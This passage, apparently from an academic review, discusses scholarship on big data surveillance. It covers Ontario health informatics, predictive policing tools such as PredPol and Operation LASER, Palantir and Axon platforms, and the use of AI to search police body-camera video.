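*Gaps in the gaze* (French, 2014) is the issue's most direct challenge to how people were writing about big data. French interviewed 38 key informants and studied documents about a large regional public health information system in Ontario, Canada. The province had been trying to improve its disease surveillance since the 2003 SARS outbreak, also the setting for French's (2009) dissertation, *Tracing the Material Dimensions of Information in Ontario's Public Health System*. French uses the difficulties of installing the system to show how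 much work it takes to record an illness.

French calls this work "informatic practice", meaning all the labour that turns events into information, including data entry. In an invented example, 1,000 people get food poisoning, one in five sees a doctor, half of those give a sample, and staff enter nine in ten of the results correctly. Even with a faster computer, the system would hold only 90 correct records, and a single outbreak might look like two if one clinic entered the date symptoms began and another entered the date of the test.

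Enthusiasts leave this labour out when they promise a revolution, and French argues that critics do too. Surveillance scholars had warned for years about merging separate databases, assuming that the merging would work. Aradau and Blanke made a similar complaint about critics of the security agencies a year later. The labour has continued since. In *Maintaining and Repairing the Cancer Registries’ Regime of Knowing*, Lambotte and Martin-Scholz observed the staff of cancer registries in France under the national AI strategy and describe the repair work that followed three breakdowns.

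French's findings weaken any argument that assumes that trying to collect as much data as possible brings the power it is supposed to bring. They do not refute Andrejevic and Gates, who describe the attempt but do not say that anyone has succeeded. How much the findings weaken such an argument depends on how the records are made. Telephone companies log calls and locations automatically, whereas a clinic's records depend on patients who seek help and staff who have time to fill in forms.

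Incomplete records can still do harm. A health department that misses nine-tenths of an outbreak may send inspectors to the wrong restaurant, and the owner will have to deal with them however poor the data were. Police databases contain both number plates that cameras record automatically and arrest records, which exist only because an officer stopped someone and wrote it down.

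## From big data to AI-based monitoring

Three years after the special issue, Andrejevic (2017) wrote about predictive policing, which runs on records like these. *To Preempt a Thief* contrasts two ways surveillance can control people. Like Bentham's prison, panoptic surveillance depends on people knowing that someone may be watching. For example, a patrol car with only a uniformed mannequin inside slows traffic, at least for a while. Environmental surveillance acts on people's surroundings and works even if they don't know about it. If software predicts a break-in on a certain street and the police send a car there, the burglar runs into an officer whether or not he knows about the software.

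A panoptic system relies on people to restrain themselves because they might be watched, so the police need to watch only some of them some of the time. People must know that the system exists, but it can have gaps as long as nobody knows where they are. An environmental system doesn't rely on self-restraint, so it can be secret, but the police must catch each offence as it begins. They can't tell in advance where a pattern will turn up, so they need data about everyone and can always use more. This adds a reason for the unlimited collection that Andrejevic and Gates had described in 2014.

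The contrast is less sharp in practice. The researchers behind PredPol, a forecasting program, claimed that patrols following its predictions cut crime by 4.3 offences a week, or 7.4%, compared with the level expected without them. Patrols planned by human analysts prevented about two a week. If the figures are right, many of these crimes probably never began because a would-be thief saw a police car, which is ordinary deterrence. Andrejevic accepts that environmental surveillance can also make people discipline themselves, but says this is not its defining purpose.

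One of Andrejevic's own examples is panoptic. A Chicago police program produced a "heat list" of roughly 400 people it rated most likely to be involved in violent crime. An officer went to the home of one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, to warn him that the police were watching. Andrejevic recognises this as the older, targeted kind of policing with a forecast added. The term "environmental surveillance" therefore fits forecasts about places better than forecasts about people.

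Andrejevic worries mainly that prediction displaces explanation. PredPol adapted its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks, and one of its developers said that "in a sense, crime is just a physical process". HunchLab, another program, used the locations of bars and churches, the dates of home games and the phases of the moon. One finding was that aggravated assaults in Chicago were less common on windier days. A police chief can move patrols accordingly without anyone having to ask what leads people to commit assault.

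But a city can both send out patrols and pay for youth clubs. To show that the first displaces the second, Andrejevic points to a federal grant program that had supported community crime prevention. Its funding dropped sharply after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2004 a program focused on equipment and training replaced it. That was years before police forces bought software like PredPol, so the software can't have caused the change. The change and the software may both have come from the same shift in priorities.

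### Operationalism, environmentality and framelessness

In 2019 Andrejevic named three characteristics of automated surveillance. Each takes a part of the 2014 argument further.

*Operationalism* means using data to trigger a response, without necessarily warning anyone or explaining anything. A visible camera over a shop door is meant to deter thieves, whereas a door that locks when software classifies someone as a likely thief works regardless of what that person thinks. The 2014 introduction described organisations that find patterns and then intervene, a process in which somebody can still decide whether to act. An operational system reduces or removes that discretion.

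*Environmentality* means control through surroundings. Andrejevic expects that speeding will disappear once self-driving cars dominate the roads, because the cars will keep to the limit whatever their passengers want. A speed bump also controls drivers without persuading them, but its height can't change with the traffic. Networked cars and electronic billboards can adjust continuously to the data they collect, much as van Otterlo's automated experiments would. Andrejevic thus gives a more specific account of how organisations intervene than the 2014 argument did.

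*Framelessness* means that nothing is excluded from data collection. Factory managers could once watch workers only on the factory floor, but a phone can keep collecting data after its owner goes home. The concept extends the 2014 argument about indiscriminate collection to new places and new kinds of sensor, such as those that measure mood or the body.

Framelessness is a tendency, since no system records everything, and van Dijck had already shown that designers choose what a system can record. Andrejevic calls total capture impossible. He thinks the danger is in acting as if it were possible, because each failed prediction then becomes a reason to collect more data. This protects his argument from the objection that the systems often fail, but also makes it harder to test, since both success and failure would lead to more collection.

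In 2019 he kept scholars' old definition of surveillance as purposeful and focused attention to personal details, and suggested only adding profit to its list of purposes.

### What changed in Los Angeles

In *Big Data Surveillance*, the sociologist Sarah Brayne (2017) reports two and a half years of fieldwork on what Los Angeles Police Department officers did with such systems. She interviewed and observed 75 people and re-interviewed 31 of them one to five times. She also rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, watched analysts at work and spoke to employees of PredPol and Palantir, a company whose software joins separate databases. Some divisions adopted the tools during her fieldwork, so she could compare practice before and after.

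Her article has the same main title as the 2014 introduction but cites neither Andrejevic nor Gates. Where it agrees with them, the agreement is independent support, not evidence of their influence. She found five changes:

| Change | Example | Amplification or break |
|---|---|---|
| Scores supplement officers' judgement of risk | Points for a criminal history and for each police contact | Mostly amplification |
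| Data serve to predict crime as well as to explain it | Daily maps of likely crime locations | Mostly amplification |
| Automatic alerts supplement searches | A phone message when a court issues a warrant in a chosen area | Some of each |
| Databases include people who have had no police contact | Cameras that record every passing number plate | Break |
| Separate databases are joined | Police records linked with foreclosure data | Break |

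The scores came from Operation LASER, a program that began in 2011. A person received five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Each police contact added one point. Officers stopped people with high scores more often, which raised the scores further. Someone stopped every two weeks would gain 26 points in a year, more than the 20 from the other four categories combined. Brayne still classes this as amplification, because officers had always watched people they considered dangerous.

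PredPol also extended an existing practice, sending patrols to places with many recent crimes. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and marked boxes on a map where officers were to spend their spare time on patrol. Many officers told Brayne they already knew where the crime was. Some also resented a system that could be used to check on them, and their union had resisted switching on the devices that tracked patrol cars.

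Number plate readers were a bigger change. They photograph every passing car and record the time and location, and the police mostly store the results in case an investigation needs them. After someone left a body in a remote spot near a tourist attraction, detectives looked up which cars a nearby reader had recorded at about that time. It had captured three plates, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city near Los Angeles. The detectives guessed that the Compton car was the most likely match, found that its registered owner belonged to a gang at war with the victim's, and obtained a search warrant. The police had collected the data before they had a target, which is the order Andrejevic and Gates described in 2014.

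Palantir's software then let officers search many sources together. An officer who looked up one man could see his cars, phone numbers, housemates and relatives, including people the police had never met. The department was working to add hospital cameras and the names, addresses and phone numbers of pizza chains' customers. Searches also became data, and one detective could see how often others had looked up a name. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," said the detective, who took frequent searches as a bad sign.

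These results support the 2014 introduction's account of data collection more than its account of prediction, which it had presented as the main novelty. In Los Angeles, prediction was the more familiar part, and the new part was storing data about people who weren't suspected of anything and linking it to other data. However, PredPol is a weak test of the claim about prediction, because a program that uses only three kinds of input can't find the unexpected correlations that interested Andrejevic. Brayne chose the Los Angeles department because it was ahead of others, so her findings don't show what a typical police force was doing.

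The fieldwork also shows that awareness of being watched still matters. One officer hoped that a man with a high score would notice the attention and think, "they know who I am". Brayne's earlier research found that people who have been stopped, arrested or imprisoned tend to avoid hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep records. If the police can search those records, more people may stay away, including some who need a doctor.

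### Promises, contracts and police video

A civilian employee of the Los Angeles police complained to Brayne that the department kept collecting data in the hope that "something good will just happen". Brayne had expected police forces at trade conferences to tell software companies what they needed, but more often the companies demonstrated a product, usually in a military setting, and asked whether the police would like something similar.

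Businesses have the same trouble turning data into results. In *Big Data and surveillance* (2020), Ball and Webster introduce six articles on how organisations use analytics and conclude that its power is "far from a done deal". Its value depends on staff, skills, management and older computer systems. Marketing departments, for example, may resist analysts who want to replace their creative judgement with data. The editorial does not itself measure the gap between data and results, but it draws on research inside firms and public services. It is also consistent with French's finding that records take a great deal of labour. Ball and Webster, like Brayne, cite neither Andrejevic nor Gates.

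They also warn that weak results don't make surveillance harmless. One company in the research they cite was content for customers to find its use of their data "spooky" but not "creepy". Customers lose their privacy as soon as a firm collects intimate information about them, even if the firm takes years to learn how to profit from it.

Predictive policing has partly followed this course. The Los Angeles police ended Operation LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early user of the software, banned predictive policing that year. Forecasting didn't disappear with these programs. *Platform Policing and the Real Time Cop* (Wilson, 2019) had already described it as increasingly just one component of larger cloud-based police systems. *Predictive Policing and the Platformization of Police Work* (Egbert, 2019) agreed that people had often exaggerated its revolutionary potential,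 but argued that its methods of analysing crime data were new.

Gates's *Policing as Digital Platform* (2019) is about Axon Enterprise, one of the companies that build these larger systems. Axon began as Taser, a maker of stun guns, and used its contacts with police departments to sell them body cameras. It also sells the software they use to store the video. Gates argues that Axon aims to become an intermediary within and among police agencies and to make money from the data they produce. She expects police work to move in this direction even if a rival such as Palantir, Amazon or Microsoft overtakes Axon.

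This adds to the 2014 account of who controls the data. In the Snowden disclosures, the government obtained data that companies had gathered for their own reasons, whereas with body cameras, public employees gather the data and a company runs the system that stores it. A police department that wants to change supplier may have to move years of evidence, which gives the company leverage over the department. Gates has also studied the use of video outside policing. Her piece for *Critical Media Forensics* (2022), in *In Media Res*, is about how journalists used forensic methods to investigate the attack on the US Capitol.

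Marciniak's *Infrastructure shortcuts* cites Gates's Axon article, alongside Egbert and Wilson, for the point that police platforms combine data from inside and outside the force. Iliadis and Acker (2022) also cite it in *The seer and the seen*, their study of Palantir. They name Andrejevic's *iSpy* among the classic works they build on, and they cite a 2020 article on pre-emption that he wrote with Lina Dencik and Emiliano Treré. They do not cite the 2014 introduction, and neither does Andrejevic's 2017 article. These citations show that both editors influenced research on police technology, but through work they did before or after the introduction.

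Iliadis and Acker analysed 155 Palantir patents, totalling more than 5,000 pages. The patents describe software that labels people, phones, addresses and payments in a common format so that a user can follow the links between them. One patent covers forecasting crime. Patents show what a company hopes to sell and don't prove that it works, but customers have paid for much of what these patents describe. Iliadis and Acker found 940 US government contracts with Palantir between 2007 and 2021, worth over $1.5 billion.

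### Video that nobody had watched

Body cameras are now standard for most American police. They record millions of hours of video, and nobody watches the vast majority of it, according to WBHM's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*. If a department has 1,000 officers who each record two hours on 200 shifts a year, it collects 400,000 hours of video annually. Watching it all would take 250 people, each viewing 1,600 hours a year. If software could transcribe an hour for ten cents, transcribing everything would cost $40,000, and an officer could then search the transcripts for a name or ask for a summary of everything a particular person had said.

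This weakens the distinction between metadata and content that officials relied on after Snowden's disclosures. Language models can now process conversations as well as call records, so an agency gains less by leaving the content out. Recordings that were too long to be worth playing can be searched as easily as a list of calls.

AI-based monitoring also returns attention to the individual. In 2014, preparing a file on one person still took an analyst's time, so an agency had to choose whom to investigate. If a model can summarize each person in a database for a few cents, the agency can keep a file on everyone whose data it collects. The main difference between bulk collection and targeted surveillance is then whether anyone reads the file.

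In 2017, Andrejevic noted that people reacted more strongly to the thought of someone reading their data than to the thought of a database. The FBI's attempt to unlock one dead gunman's iPhone after the San Bernardino mass shooting seemed to trouble Americans more than the NSA's collection of their own phone records. He suggested that people picture somebody going through their files, while data miners think in terms of patterns. Software that reads messages and describes what they say is closer to what people pictured, although no human needs to be involved.

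The same tools can be used to monitor the police. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes researchers who use AI to study body-camera video as data about how officers behave. It recalls Tyre Nichols, who died three days after Memphis officers pulled him from his car and beat him in 2023. They never explained why they had stopped him. Video of the beating became key evidence at the officers' trial, but most stops never reach a court. Software could check thousands of recordings for stops in which the officer gave no reason, and a department could retrain those officers before anybody was hurt. Whether this happens depends on who may search the recordings, which is the point of Andrejevic's big data divide. A resident who thinks officers treat her neighbourhood badly usually can't search the department's archive.

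A search still begins with a person's question, but R Street's policy study *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025) describes "agentic" AI that looks for threats, raises alerts and makes decisions. This is close to what Andrejevic meant by operationalism. The description is not evidence that police forces let such software act alone. R Street sees benefits in AI review, including greater transparency, but warns that what seems harmless elsewhere looks like state control at a political protest in a public park.

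Automated reading does not solve the problem of rare targets. In a day, a model could read all the messages of the roughly 300,000 people whom software flagged in the earlier example, saving analysts a great deal of work. But it could clear an innocent person only if her messages contained something that set her apart from a plotter, and a careful plotter may write nothing incriminating. Automated reading also creates new errors. A transcript that drops the word "not" can turn a denial into a confession, and an officer who sees only the summary has no reason to check the recording.

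Brayne argued in 2017 that American privacy law was out of date because it mostly controlled the collection of data, and that it also needed to cover later uses. Body-camera video strengthens her case. Officers recorded many hours of it before any software could search it, so a rule about what to record would have had to anticipate what later software could find.
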